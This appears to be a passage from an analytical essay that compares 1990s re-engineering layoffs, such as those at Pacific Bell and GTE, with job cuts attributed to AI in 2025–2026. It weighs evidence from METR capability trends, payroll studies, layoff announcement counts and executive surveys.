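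Varun Grover, an information-systems scholar, also thinks companies are repeating the mistake of the 1990s. In *Quick Thoughts On Why AI Won’t Work Unless We Redesign Work*, he recommends breaking each process into tasks and deciding which AI should do, which it should help people do, and which people should keep. He wants most of the redesign to help people rather than replace them. Otherwise, he warns, an AI system can draft a document, a person edits it, the system summarises the edits, and the cycle continues because nobody has settled who is responsible for what.

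Heaton places the error earlier, with executives who neglected the work for years and then hired outsiders to map processes that their own employees could have described. He works for the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota-style continuous improvement. He thinks re-engineering went wrong because it excluded those employees, and that an AI redesign by experts without them would go wrong too. Davenport still favours large redesigns that cross departments. Both think that cutting staff first is a mistake, but Heaton also puts part of the blame on re-engineering itself, which makes his view closer to Strassmann's than to Hammer's.

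All these arguments imply that, as a safeguard, an employer should redesign the work and measure the results before deciding how many people it needs. *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, by Hoque, Davenport and Scade, gives similar advice. It cites a survey of 600 human resources leaders who had made AI-driven layoffs in the year to February 2026. Only 8.4% said that the restructuring had delivered what it promised and that they would do the same again. The paper also reports that nearly a quarter of HR leaders admitted to deciding on layoffs without first testing the business case, and that 55% said the layoffs had not been worthwhile because AI needed more human oversight than expected. In another survey it cites, only 2% of organisations had made large staff cuts based on AI they had actually put to use.

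These figures are good evidence that hasty cuts often disappoint the managers who make them. They are weaker evidence for redesigning first, because Hoque and colleagues do not compare these employers with others that redesigned before cutting. Some of the disappointment may also be due to the limits of the AI systems available at the time, which have since improved.

Pacific Bell's Centrex trial shows how easily an employer could nominally follow the safeguard and still misjudge how many staff it needs. If the company had based its staffing on four keen volunteers handling simple orders, it would have counted on gains that the regions did not achieve. An insurer planning to replace claims clerks would need to record how quickly and accurately they work now, then test the AI system with ordinary clerks on the full range of claims, including disputed ones, because a demonstration on routine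 claims would provide little evidence of how many clerks it could spare. It would also need to count the time people spend checking and correcting the system.

### How often re-engineering failed

Writers on every side of this argument use the claim that 50% to 70% of re-engineering projects failed. Kleiner makes the strongest version of the claim, writing that a series of studies in the early 1990s established that 70% or more of the projects had made things worse, but he does not name the studies. Heaton repeats the figure and cites Kleiner. The range of 50% to 70% comes from Hammer and Champy, cited by Pruijt, who gave it as an unscientific estimate of the share of organisations that did not achieve the dramatic results they had intended. Under that definition, a project could fail and still leave the company better off.

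The Centrex project was meant to cut costs by at least 75% but cut them by 50% at best, so it was a failure by Hammer and Champy's standard. Pacific Bell's managers still formally recognised it as a success.

The figure also doesn't show why projects failed. According to Vansina and Taillieu, Hammer blamed the way companies carried out re-engineering more than any flaw in the concept. Vansina and Taillieu suspected that the remaining staff were too distressed to work well and that companies had lost too much tacit knowledge by dismissing people. If they were right, layoffs caused some projects to fail even where the new process was well designed.

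Supporting the misuse view would require comparing companies that redesigned their work thoroughly with those that did not. The nearest evidence is a 1993 study of 20 companies by Gene Hall and two co-authors from the consulting firm McKinsey. As Vansina and Taillieu summarise it, companies saved more when their redesigns reached further into the organisation, changing things such as roles, incentives and skills as well as technology. But the study measured success by cost savings, which companies can also achieve by dismissing people. Four of the five projects that achieved their projected effect also had new chief executives, so the change of leadership may explain part of their success.

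### If misuse was the normal result

Those who think that layoffs were built into re-engineering have a strong reply. If most companies cut staff without redesigning the work properly, as the founders claim, then misuse was the normal way to use the method, and anyone forecasting the effects of AI should expect similar misuse. Kleiner, who admired process redesign, explained that executives wanted results and that staff reductions were the easiest to measure. The founders had no theory to show that cutting staff would fail, so they could say only that it was wrong.

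Davenport's explanation of AI washing supports the same conclusion. If redesign takes many months and a layoff announcement takes an afternoon, the announcement will still be easier when executives have good advice. They had such advice in the 1990s. Strassmann published his in June 1994, and Davenport's work for Pacific Bell did not stop the company from announcing more job cuts than its designs could support.

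Careful redesign did not rule out mass job cuts either. GTE, another American telephone company, created eight employee-led teams to map its main processes. The teams visited more than 40 sites and conducted more than 1,000 interviews. An insider's account in strategy+business reports that GTE reduced the work of correcting billing errors by 54% and total billing costs by 28%. GTE's method was much closer to what Strassmann recommended than to an axe and a machine gun. Yet in January 1994 GTE also announced a plan to eliminate 17,000 jobs over three years. Redesigning and measuring first can stop an employer from dismissing people whose work still needs doing, but it does not protect people whose work the redesign eliminates.

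Defenders of the method can answer that a company which handled its people badly was not doing "real" re-engineering, to use Champy's word. But if they decide this only after seeing the outcome, no outcome could count against the method. They also had a commercial reason to prefer this answer, because a consultant who believes that clients misapplied his method can continue to sell it. Davenport went on to Ernst & Young and later Andersen Consulting, Champy became chairman of Perot Systems' consulting practice, and Hammer ran his own firm. Davenport now advises Deloitte, one of the large firms that Heaton expects to profit from selling redesign when AI investments disappoint. Heaton's institute and organisational consultants such as Vansina also have their own alternatives to promote.

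These interests give little reason to doubt Davenport's account of Pacific Bell. The account was unflattering to a client, and it agrees with the company's filings and the Centrex study, though Ernst & Young's research centre helped pay for that study. The interests give more reason to doubt the claim that redesign would have worked if companies had done it properly, because the founders chose most of the successful cases themselves.

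Pacific Bell's employees had different degrees of protection from its plans to cut the workforce. The managers who sued relied on a company job security plan that, according to their lawyer, required Pacific Bell to help them look for new jobs for 60 days after giving notice. The Communications Workers of America, which represented about 33,000 employees, negotiated a three-year contract in August 1995. The contract continued their employment security, offered voluntary early retirement and set up a $16 million training programme, while Pacific Bell went on refining its plans for the cuts.

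## The view that AI differs too much for the comparison to hold

The previous two views assume that AI will reach workplaces much as re-engineering did, through projects that managers plan, announce and carry out over months or years. If AI arrives differently, the 1990s may be a poor guide, whoever was to blame for the layoffs. The people whose claims best support this argument were discussing AI itself, not comparing it with re-engineering.

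Davenport is one of them. In Babson Thought & Action's *AI, Jobs, and Uncertainty*, he recalls arguing that AI and people would mostly help each other, and says this "was right for about a decade". Analytical AI, as he calls it, helped companies make decisions, such as what price to charge, and replaced few jobs. Generative AI produces text and code, and agentic AI carries out tasks on its own. Davenport, one of re-engineering's founders, therefore thinks the technology has changed fundamentally, though he also thinks executives are repeating an old mistake with it.

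Dan Schulman expects a sharper break. He is the chief executive of Verizon, which was formed in 2000 by the merger of Bell Atlantic and GTE, two companies that re-engineered in the 1990s. In Fortune's *Verizon CEO Dan Schulman says AI will automate much* (2026), he says most experts think artificial general intelligence could be as little as a year away, and even the most sceptical expect it in three years. He means machines that can do "pretty much everything we can do better than we can do it". No earlier office technology would be a close precedent for that. But this is a forecast, and Schulman also says leaders should admit to their employees that they don't know what the future holds.

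Four differences between AI and re-engineering could undermine the comparison. AI can take over tasks without a redesign of the work, and it keeps improving afterwards. Employers can shrink their staff by not hiring. Many of the exposed workers are professionals without a union. An AI system may also make decisions itself.

### Taking over tasks without a redesign

Re-engineering was slow because a company had to work out a new process, write the software and retrain people before it gained anything. A clerk can give a task to a general-purpose AI model right away, without changing the rest of the process. When the developer releases a better model, the employer gets the improvement without starting another project.

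METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how fast they improve. Its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the "50%-task-completion time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. They measure length by how long the task typically takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

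Pacific Bell allowed 18 months to roll out its redesigned Centrex process and needed about twice that. At METR's rate, a time horizon doubles five times in 18 months, to 32 times its original length. If a company tested an AI system and then negotiated over the results for 18 months, the system would be obsolete by the end. The same trend gives an employer a better argument for an anticipatory layoff than Pacific Bell had, because a capability missing today may exist by the time the staff have left.

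That argument works only if METR's trend also holds for the employer's work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the results do not measure how many jobs AI can displace. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from the research group Epoch AI, likewise found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models are easier to train in those fields because a computer can check the answers. An insurer, by contrast, may not learn for months whether it settled a disputed claim correctly.

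METR also tried tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. They are improving here too, but nobody can yet reliably estimate a doubling time.

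The rate at which AI is improving is more certain than its level of ability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

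Results from real work are lower still. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They did much better at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one category. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's results. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison uses an estimate derived from other benchmark scores rather than METR's own measurements, but the gap is too large to ignore, and both companies have strong reasons to use AI well.

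Davenport adds that the technology is generally the easiest part. Redesigning processes, connecting AI to existing systems and retraining staff all take much longer. In Hammer's example, an insurance application spent 22 days in process but received only 17 minutes of work. Without a redesigned process, an AI system that did that work instantly would still leave the customer waiting nearly 22 days.

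Yet the number of clerks an insurer needs depends much more on the minutes of work than on the days of waiting. An insurer could therefore use AI to cut staff without redesigning anything, and its customers would notice no improvement. This weakens the claim that redesign has to come first, although faster service would still require it.

Re-engineering's promoters also promised gains with no obvious end. Bell Atlantic, for example, planned a redesign in which each stage would make the previous one obsolete. METR, by contrast, has measured actual improvement in AI. Continuing improvement mostly affects the scale of opposition, since cuts may reach more occupations and come in repeated rounds. Workers can object to later rounds in the same ways as to the first, but they would need agreements that cover later versions of a system as well as the one their employer has just installed.

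### Vacancies instead of layoffs

Laid-off workers have lost something and know who is responsible. An employer can shrink its workforce just as much by leaving vacancies unfilled, and then no worker is in that position.

The best evidence that this is happening comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), last updated in August. It uses American payroll records from ADP that follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups according to how far language models could take over their tasks, then compares employment by age.

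They found no widespread loss of jobs. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (89 divided by 110 is about 0.81). The 19% is a gap between two groups of occupations, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated.

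The gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If employers had been dismissing young staff because of AI, departures should have risen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one contrary study, in which Hyman and co-authors found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

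Other researchers have challenged the link with AI:

| Alternative explanation | Result when Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|
| Higher interest rates from March 2022 | The gap between the most and least exposed groups stayed at 18 percentage points |
| Remote work, which may discourage firms from hiring beginners | The gap fell to 15 points |
| A decline that began before ChatGPT | Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and were back at their earlier relative level by November 2022, then fell about 17 points below it |
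| Differences in workers' education | The gap fell to 9 points |

Education is the most serious of these. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so their young workers may have suffered from something else that affected graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may also affect graduates most because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. Adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range.

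The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national census survey, although the two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. Because ADP anonymised its clients, nobody can check whether the firms that hired fewer beginners were the ones that had adopted AI. The paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim to show that AI caused them. There is good evidence that hiring of young people in exposed occupations has weakened, but less evidence that AI is the reason.

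These results are also hard to reconcile with the view that AI repeats re-engineering. If AI were producing Pruijt's exchangeable workers, employment should be shifting from experienced specialists to lower-paid beginners. In the payroll data, employment of beginners fell, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The declines were largest where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with the work. However, experience may protect clerks less than it protects professionals. In occupations with few graduates, the gap extended to workers up to age 30.

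Companies in the 1990s also shrank without dismissing people, as Pacific Bell did through early retirement. But employees can refuse early retirement, so the employer has to make it worth accepting. A graduate who never receives an offer has no such bargaining power and may not know the job existed. A process-change clause, which forbids layoffs caused by new technology or redesigned work, would not help the graduate unless the union contract also required the employer to fill vacancies.

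Because of this difference, there is no dismissal to reverse, so any dispute has to be about staffing levels, workloads or training places, and existing staff, colleges or politicians will be the ones to raise it. Employers may eventually have a reason to reconsider too. Davenport asks where a company that hires no beginners today will find experienced staff later. A shortage would come years after the saving, and a different chief executive may have to deal with it.

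### Professionals without unions

Most professionals in American private companies have no union. If AI mainly threatens software developers and analysts, they seem to have little to learn from the strikes and contracts of telephone workers.

AI reaches further into graduate occupations than most earlier automation did, but the exposed workforce is more mixed than this suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list bank tellers, bookkeeping clerks, file clerks and receptionists among the workers with relatively high exposure. They do much the same work as the staff of Ford's accounts payable department did. Women are in more exposed occupations than men at every age.

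Re-engineering also affected non-union and white-collar workers. Its model cases were offices, and it removed supervisors and middle managers as well as clerks. During the restructuring at Pacific Bell, union members had a contract, while managers had only a company job security plan, and some of them sued. The 1990s record therefore includes people in the position of today's professionals.

So this difference affects how common each kind of opposition is more than which kinds workers can use. If more of the affected workers resemble Pacific Bell's managers, there should be more individual lawsuits and negotiated departures and fewer strikes. The re-engineering literature has limited evidence on how such workers fared, because it covers what executives did to middle managers in much more detail than how the managers responded.

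### Systems that make decisions

An AI system can refuse an insurance claim or recommend which employee to dismiss, and an agentic system can then act on its conclusion. Ford's database only checked whether a delivery matched an order.

Other companies of the period, such as American Express and Mutual Benefit Life, did use expert systems to supply judgement. From the start, then, re-engineering included replacing specialists with a machine's advice, and defenders of the comparison can fairly say that AI extends the practice.

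The extension is still large. Specialists supplied an expert system's knowledge, so they could in principle find the rule behind a piece of bad advice and correct it. A language model's answers don't come from rules that anyone wrote, and it will attempt far more kinds of case. Davenport notes that current systems still make basic errors while appearing confident.

Mutual Benefit also kept a person in charge of every file, and an AI deployment may do the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI has an interest in reassuring the public about this, but it also has an unusually strong incentive to automate research. Its continued reliance on people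 for these decisions suggests that doing a task can still be separated from deciding what follows from it.

When a person still makes the decision, AI resembles Mutual Benefit's expert system on a larger scale, and the likely complaints are familiar ones about skill, pressure and blame. If the system decides alone, people who never worked for the company also have a reason to object. Even if no clerk lost a job, a claimant it wrongly refuses will want an explanation and a correction, which differ from a dismissed clerk's demands. The 1990s offer little guidance on this kind of opposition.

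### Arguing from one case

Even if AI resembled re-engineering in all four respects, predicting from a single historical episode would still be a problem, because re-engineering coincided with other pressures on companies. The American economy entered a recession in the summer of 1990, just as Hammer's article appeared. Deregulation was exposing telephone companies, airlines and banks to new competitors, and large shareholders were pressing executives to raise returns. Each of these could have led companies to cut staff without any new theory of business processes.

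At Pacific Bell, the effects of re-engineering are hard to separate from those of competition. Its parent company was already cutting jobs to prepare for competition before re-engineering began, and competition was much closer by the time Pacific Bell announced 10,000 job cuts. Re-engineering may have made this second round larger, or given the company a better way to explain it, but one company's history isn't enough to establish what would have happened without re-engineering.

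AI has also arrived alongside other changes. Interest rates rose shortly before ChatGPT appeared, many firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and remote work had changed how they trained beginners. If AI job cuts turn out just as re-engineering's did, with large announcements, unfinished systems and overworked remaining staff, the common cause might be the effect of technology on workers' bargaining power, as labour process scholars believe. It might equally be that executives under financial pressure cut staff and attribute the cuts to whatever technology is current. The outcome alone would not distinguish between these explanations, and they call for different safeguards.

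A low number of layoffs in a growing economy would be hard to interpret for the same reason. It would not prove that AI is harmless to workers, because a recession might bring the cuts that growth had postponed.

Expectations about AI also depend on the choice of precedent. Davenport cites research showing that the number of bank tellers stayed relatively stable for decades after cash machines and online banking arrived. That history suggests AI will change jobs without eliminating many, whereas Bell Atlantic's plan suggests it will eliminate many. Both are real cases of office automation, and people tend to choose the one that fits what they already think.

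Comparisons within a period are more reliable than comparisons between periods, because the companies share the same economy. UPS and Pacific Bell both re-engineered in the 1990s, and UPS ended up giving its drivers more time and less supervision. The recession cannot explain that difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues similarly compared occupations within the same firm, so that a bad month for the whole firm could not produce the result. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations still tended to fall, but the estimates were less precise and changed more when the researchers revised how they processed the data.

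The order of events inside a company is also useful evidence. If an employer announces how many jobs it will cut before it knows what its new system can do, the system's measured performance cannot have determined the number, whatever the state of the economy. Pacific Bell's records show that this was true of its 10,000 job cuts. But a handful of well-documented companies is too few to estimate how often employers did this in the 1990s, let alone how often they do it with AI.

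## Whether the technology caused the job cuts or served as the reason given

National statistics and large surveys cover far more employers than the case histories do, but in much less detail. In both periods, they suggest that the technology eliminated fewer jobs than the layoff announcements implied. American employers announced a great many job cuts in 1993, yet the risk of losing a long-held job was falling. Employers have blamed AI for many more cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but studies of payroll records find modest effects, mostly from reduced hiring.

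### The layoffs of 1993

To describe the damage of the re-engineering years, Heaton writes that large American firms announced roughly 600,000 layoffs in 1993 and that 18 of the 25 biggest downsizings were at companies pursuing re-engineering. He footnotes most of the figures in his article but not these two.

The first figure is sound. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. CNN Money's *1998 record year for layoffs* (1999) gives its total for 1993 as 615,186, the highest of the decade until 1998. The second figure is hard to check because Heaton does not name the 25 companies or the person who classified them.

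Even if the figure of 18 out of 25 is right, it doesn't show that re-engineering caused the cuts. In the CSC Index survey that Balachandran cites, 69% of American companies, or about 17 in 25, had a re-engineering initiative. The Pitney Bowes survey reported by PM Network implies about 21 in 25 for the Fortune 500, and 23 in 25 for companies with more than 10,000 employees. The biggest downsizings happen at big companies, so re-engineering may have been no more common among the companies that cut most than among large companies in general.

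"Actively pursuing" re-engineering may be a stricter test than having some re-engineering initiative, which would make 18 out of 25 more striking. But showing a connection would require applying the same test to large companies that did not cut staff. Companies also used the term very loosely. According to American Banker, nearly all the largest American banks applied it to internal projects, some of which degenerated into across-the-board cost cutting. A big bank that dismissed people for any reason in those years could therefore have appeared on a list of re-engineering companies.

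IBM made the largest job cut of 1993. Fortune (2015) reports that it eliminated 60,000 jobs in July, almost a tenth of the year's total, as personal computers made its core business in mainframes obsolete. Information technology caused these job losses by reducing demand for what IBM sold, not by taking over the work of its staff. AI could cause job losses in the same way if a company's customers start using AI instead of its product. An employer that then blamed AI would be telling the truth, but would have given no evidence that AI could do the work of the people it dismissed.

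Other large employers gave investors reasons unrelated to re-engineering. In annual reports quoted by Time, Boeing, which cut 28,000 jobs, wrote of adjusting to "the market downturn", and Philip Morris, which cut 14,000, wrote of a restructuring programme to "streamline" its operations. These statements are some evidence against the claim that re-engineering was the standard excuse. But companies may have told their employees something else, and the managers in the Pitney Bowes survey thought that employees saw re-engineering as an excuse.

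### How many people lost their jobs

Announcements are a poor measure of how many people lose their jobs. A company may spread a cut over several years, achieve part of it through early retirement or abandon it, while employers expanding elsewhere make no comparable announcement. Hipple (1997), in *Worker Displacement*, used US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys of workers to count people who had lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. There were 2.8 million in 1991–92 and 2.4 million in 1993–94. The risk of such a loss fell from 3.9% to 3.2%, even though announced cuts peaked in 1993.

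This does not rule out re-engineering as a cause. The economy was recovering from the 1990–91 recession, and the recovery could have hidden the office jobs that re-engineering was eliminating. If so, the occupations and industries that re-engineers targeted should have done worse than the rest.

| Group | Lost a long-held job, 1989–90 | 1991–92 | 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers aged 20 and over | 3.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
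| Clerical and administrative support | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Executives, administrators and managers | 3.4% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 3.5% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Manufacturing | 5.0% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

The clerical figures fit the critics' account best. Clerks were as likely to lose their jobs in the recovery as in the slump, while the risk for managers fell back to its 1989–90 level. The risk in finance also stayed well above its earlier level, but it had already risen from 1.4% in 1981–82 to 3.5% in 1985–86, before anyone spoke of re-engineering. Ordinary office computing could have produced the same pattern without any radical redesign. The bureau changed its survey, so the figures from 1991–92 on are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

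Hipple also recorded why people had lost their jobs. About a quarter of the 1991–92 group said their employer had abolished their position or shift, which is probably the reason a clerk who lost a job to re-engineering would have given. Roughly 700,000 people gave this reason in each period, but their share rose to 30% in the 1993–94 group, mainly because fewer people were losing jobs for other reasons.

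Many of re-engineering's best-known cases were telephone companies, which had been shrinking for years. Keefe and Batt (1997), in *The United States*, calculate that the seven regional Bell companies eliminated 158,281 jobs in their regulated telephone businesses between 1984 and 1992, or 28% of the total. AT&T eliminated nearly 150,000 union jobs after 1984. Many of these cuts happened before re-engineering was widespread.

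Keefe and Batt connect the cuts with the break-up of AT&T's national monopoly in 1984, the deregulation that followed, and the consolidation of networks and offices that new technology made possible. They describe re-engineering as one part of a wider cost-cutting approach led by top managers and consultants. They found that the industry's productivity growth fell from 6.9% a year in the last decade of the old Bell System to between 3.5% and 4%. If machines had been taking over telephone work faster than before, productivity growth should have risen. The companies were under new pressure to cut costs, and the technology helped them do it.

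Re-engineering eliminated jobs in particular offices, such as Ford's accounts payable department. There is much less evidence that it drove the national wave of layoffs. The Los Angeles Times quoted an estimate by the researcher David Birch that Fortune 500 companies had shed 4.7 million people, a quarter of their workforce, between 1983 and 1993. Re-engineering became popular only towards the end of that decade, so at most it prolonged a decline that had other causes.

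### Announcements that name AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas now also records the reasons employers give for job cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts the cuts announced from January to November 2026 at 692,510, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports the firm's finding that employers attributed 142,393 of the cuts, or 21%, to AI. A year earlier, the figure in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) was 54,694, or under 5%.

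Cuts for all other reasons therefore fell by half. Roughly half of that decline, which had little to do with AI, came from government employers, whose announced cuts fell by 92%. The number of AI-attributed cuts rose by 160%, so their larger share is not just a result of the smaller total. But the count doesn't show whether AI replaced more people or employers mentioned AI more often.

The monthly figures make it hard to dismiss the possibility that AI was the reason given for job cuts rather than their cause. According to CME Group (2026), employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 1,300 in October and 20,992 in November. Changes in AI's ability to do people's work do not explain this fall and rise. A few large companies can determine a month's total by choosing when to announce cuts and what reason to give.

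Some of those companies were also describing plans that were years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts that month, their highest monthly total on record, and CFi.CN mentions an AI efficiency programme at Allstate. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that such companies were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". Cuts planned for 2030 depend on systems the company has not yet tried, so they are at least partly anticipatory. A long plan gives managers time to test each system before dismissing anyone, but the announcement doesn't commit them to do so.

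The count can also be too low, because it omits employers that leave vacancies unfilled and those that replace people with AI but call it restructuring. It also does not show how the country's workers are faring overall. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that unemployment fell to 4%.

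### Block

An employer's own explanation may do little to establish whether AI caused its job cuts. In February 2026, for example, the payments company Block eliminated nearly half of its workforce, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI. But Hoque and colleagues point out that he presented them as a bet on AI's future capabilities rather than a response to what it could already do for Block. He also said that some of the cuts corrected overhiring during the pandemic.

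By Dorsey's own account, Block cut jobs partly in anticipation of AI's effects and partly to correct overhiring, which it might have done without AI. His admission of overhiring is fairly credible because he did not need to make it and it made his management look worse. His explanation about AI is harder to assess because nobody outside Block knows how many people it would have kept if language models did not exist, and Dorsey may not know either.

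Executives have several reasons to cite AI for job cuts even when it contributed little. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* suggests that citing AI signals efficiency to investors and frightens the remaining staff into using the technology. The newsletter quotes Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times, who thinks that blaming AI sounds better than admitting that a cut was made to protect profit margins. It also describes technology companies that cut staff to help pay for their investments in AI. AI is a real cause of those layoffs, so they are not AI washing. But AI may not do any of the dismissed employees' work, in which case other people must do it or the company must stop doing it.

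### What executives report in surveys

Executives can be franker in a survey than in a press release. The most useful survey of their motives is by Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, who questioned 1,006 executives around the world. Work Forward quotes their results:

| What the organisation had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 39% |
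| Large headcount reductions in anticipation of AI | 21% |
| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of future AI | 29% |
| Large reductions related to actual AI implementation | 2% |

The first two rows add up to 60%, and the first three to 89%. Later descriptions blur the difference between headcount reductions and reduced hiring. Hoque, Davenport and Scade write that 60% of organisations had laid people off or reduced hiring, although the breakdown suggests that this figure excludes those that only reduced hiring. Return on AI Institute, the advisory firm that Davenport and Srinivasan founded, states in its press release *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026) that nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring, although headcount reductions make up 60 of the 89 percentage points.

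The "thirty times" figure is 60% divided by 2%, which compares anticipatory cuts of every size with only large cuts based on AI in use. For large cuts alone, the figures are 21% and 2%, a ratio of about ten to one. That gap is still large, and it is the best evidence so far that employers are cutting jobs before AI can do the work, as Pacific Bell did before it had finished redesigning its processes. The institute sells advice on measuring AI's value, so it benefits from showing that companies fail to measure it.

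The 2% covers only large reductions, so it is not the share of organisations where AI has replaced anyone. The published breakdown has no row for smaller reductions based on AI in use. In a Chief Executive survey, 31% of companies said they had already reduced headcount because of AI. Both results could be accurate if many companies have made small cuts after putting AI to use and few have made large ones.

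Survey answers also depend on how well executives know their own motives. A manager who needed to cut costs anyway, and hoped AI would help the remaining staff cope, could honestly report cuts "in anticipation of AI". Some of the 60% may therefore reflect ordinary cost cutting.

Executives' forecasts are less reliable than their reports of what they have done. Intelligibberish's *CFOs Plan 9x More AI Layoffs Than Last Year* (2026) reports that 44% of companies in a Duke University survey of about 750 chief financial officers planned AI-related cuts in 2026. The cuts would amount to about 502,000 jobs, compared with 55,000 in 2025. This comparison is misleading because the 2025 figure counts public announcements, while the projection includes unannounced cuts. John Graham, who directs the survey, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives saw were more hoped for than real.

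McKinsey found in its 2026 survey that AI-related workforce reductions over the past year had fallen well short of what respondents expected a year earlier. Even so, a larger share than in 2025 expected reductions in the year ahead. The shortfall could mean that AI disappointed them, that redesign took longer than planned, or that managers were reluctant to dismiss people. A company's intention to cut jobs because of AI is therefore weak evidence that it will.

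S&P Global found that 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies around the world, employed fewer people in January 2026 than a year before. It concluded that AI could not be the only cause. Most large companies now use AI and most had reduced their staff, so simply counting the AI users among those companies would repeat the mistake in the claim about 18 of 25 downsizings.

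### What payroll records show

Researchers who know which firms use AI and when they started can use payroll records to check whether employment changed afterwards, without relying on what employers say. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) does this for Denmark, using a national survey of firms' AI use and a register that records every wage payment each month. It identifies firms that first used AI in 2023 and compares each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. This comparison matters because the adopters were already larger than other firms and employed more people in occupations exposed to AI.

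Employment at firms that adopted AI fell further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms did. The gap was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025, and it came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Employment in AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. This is much better evidence that AI reduces employment than an executive's statement is, though firms that expected to need fewer people might also have been more willing to try AI.

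The Danish results offer little support for large companies' claims that AI caused their job cuts. The whole employment gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which rarely make the news when they decide not to fill a vacancy. The researchers found no gap in larger firms, the kind that announce thousands of cuts. Danish firms may differ from American ones, though, and the firms in the study started with the AI available in 2023.

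Many studies have no data on which firms use AI, so they compare occupations or industries by how exposed they are to it. Bonin and colleagues also tested this method. AI-exposed industries in Denmark lost jobs, but only about a quarter of that loss was due to firms adopting AI. Relying on exposure alone could therefore greatly overstate the jobs lost to AI. The American findings of Brynjolfsson and colleagues on junior hiring also rely on exposure, so they may overstate AI's effect too.

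An American study that did have data on AI spending points in the other direction. Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, combined data from the business-spending company Ramp with workforce records for more than 21,000 firms. Firms that adopted AI increased their staff by 10.2% over the next two years. Heavy spenders accounted for all the growth, and their entry-level staff grew by 12%. But adopters were already growing faster than other firms and were more likely to have venture capital, so they might have expanded just as quickly without AI. The study is good evidence that a company can use a lot of AI and still hire people, but weaker evidence that AI caused the hiring.

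Employers can also save money by paying people less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to compare 321 American occupations. They found no detectable effect on employment after 2023 but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations, concentrated among low earners. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that employment adjusted but wages did not. The difference may be due to the countries' labour markets or to a flaw in one of the methods. A count of layoffs or a study of employment alone could miss much of AI's effect on workers.

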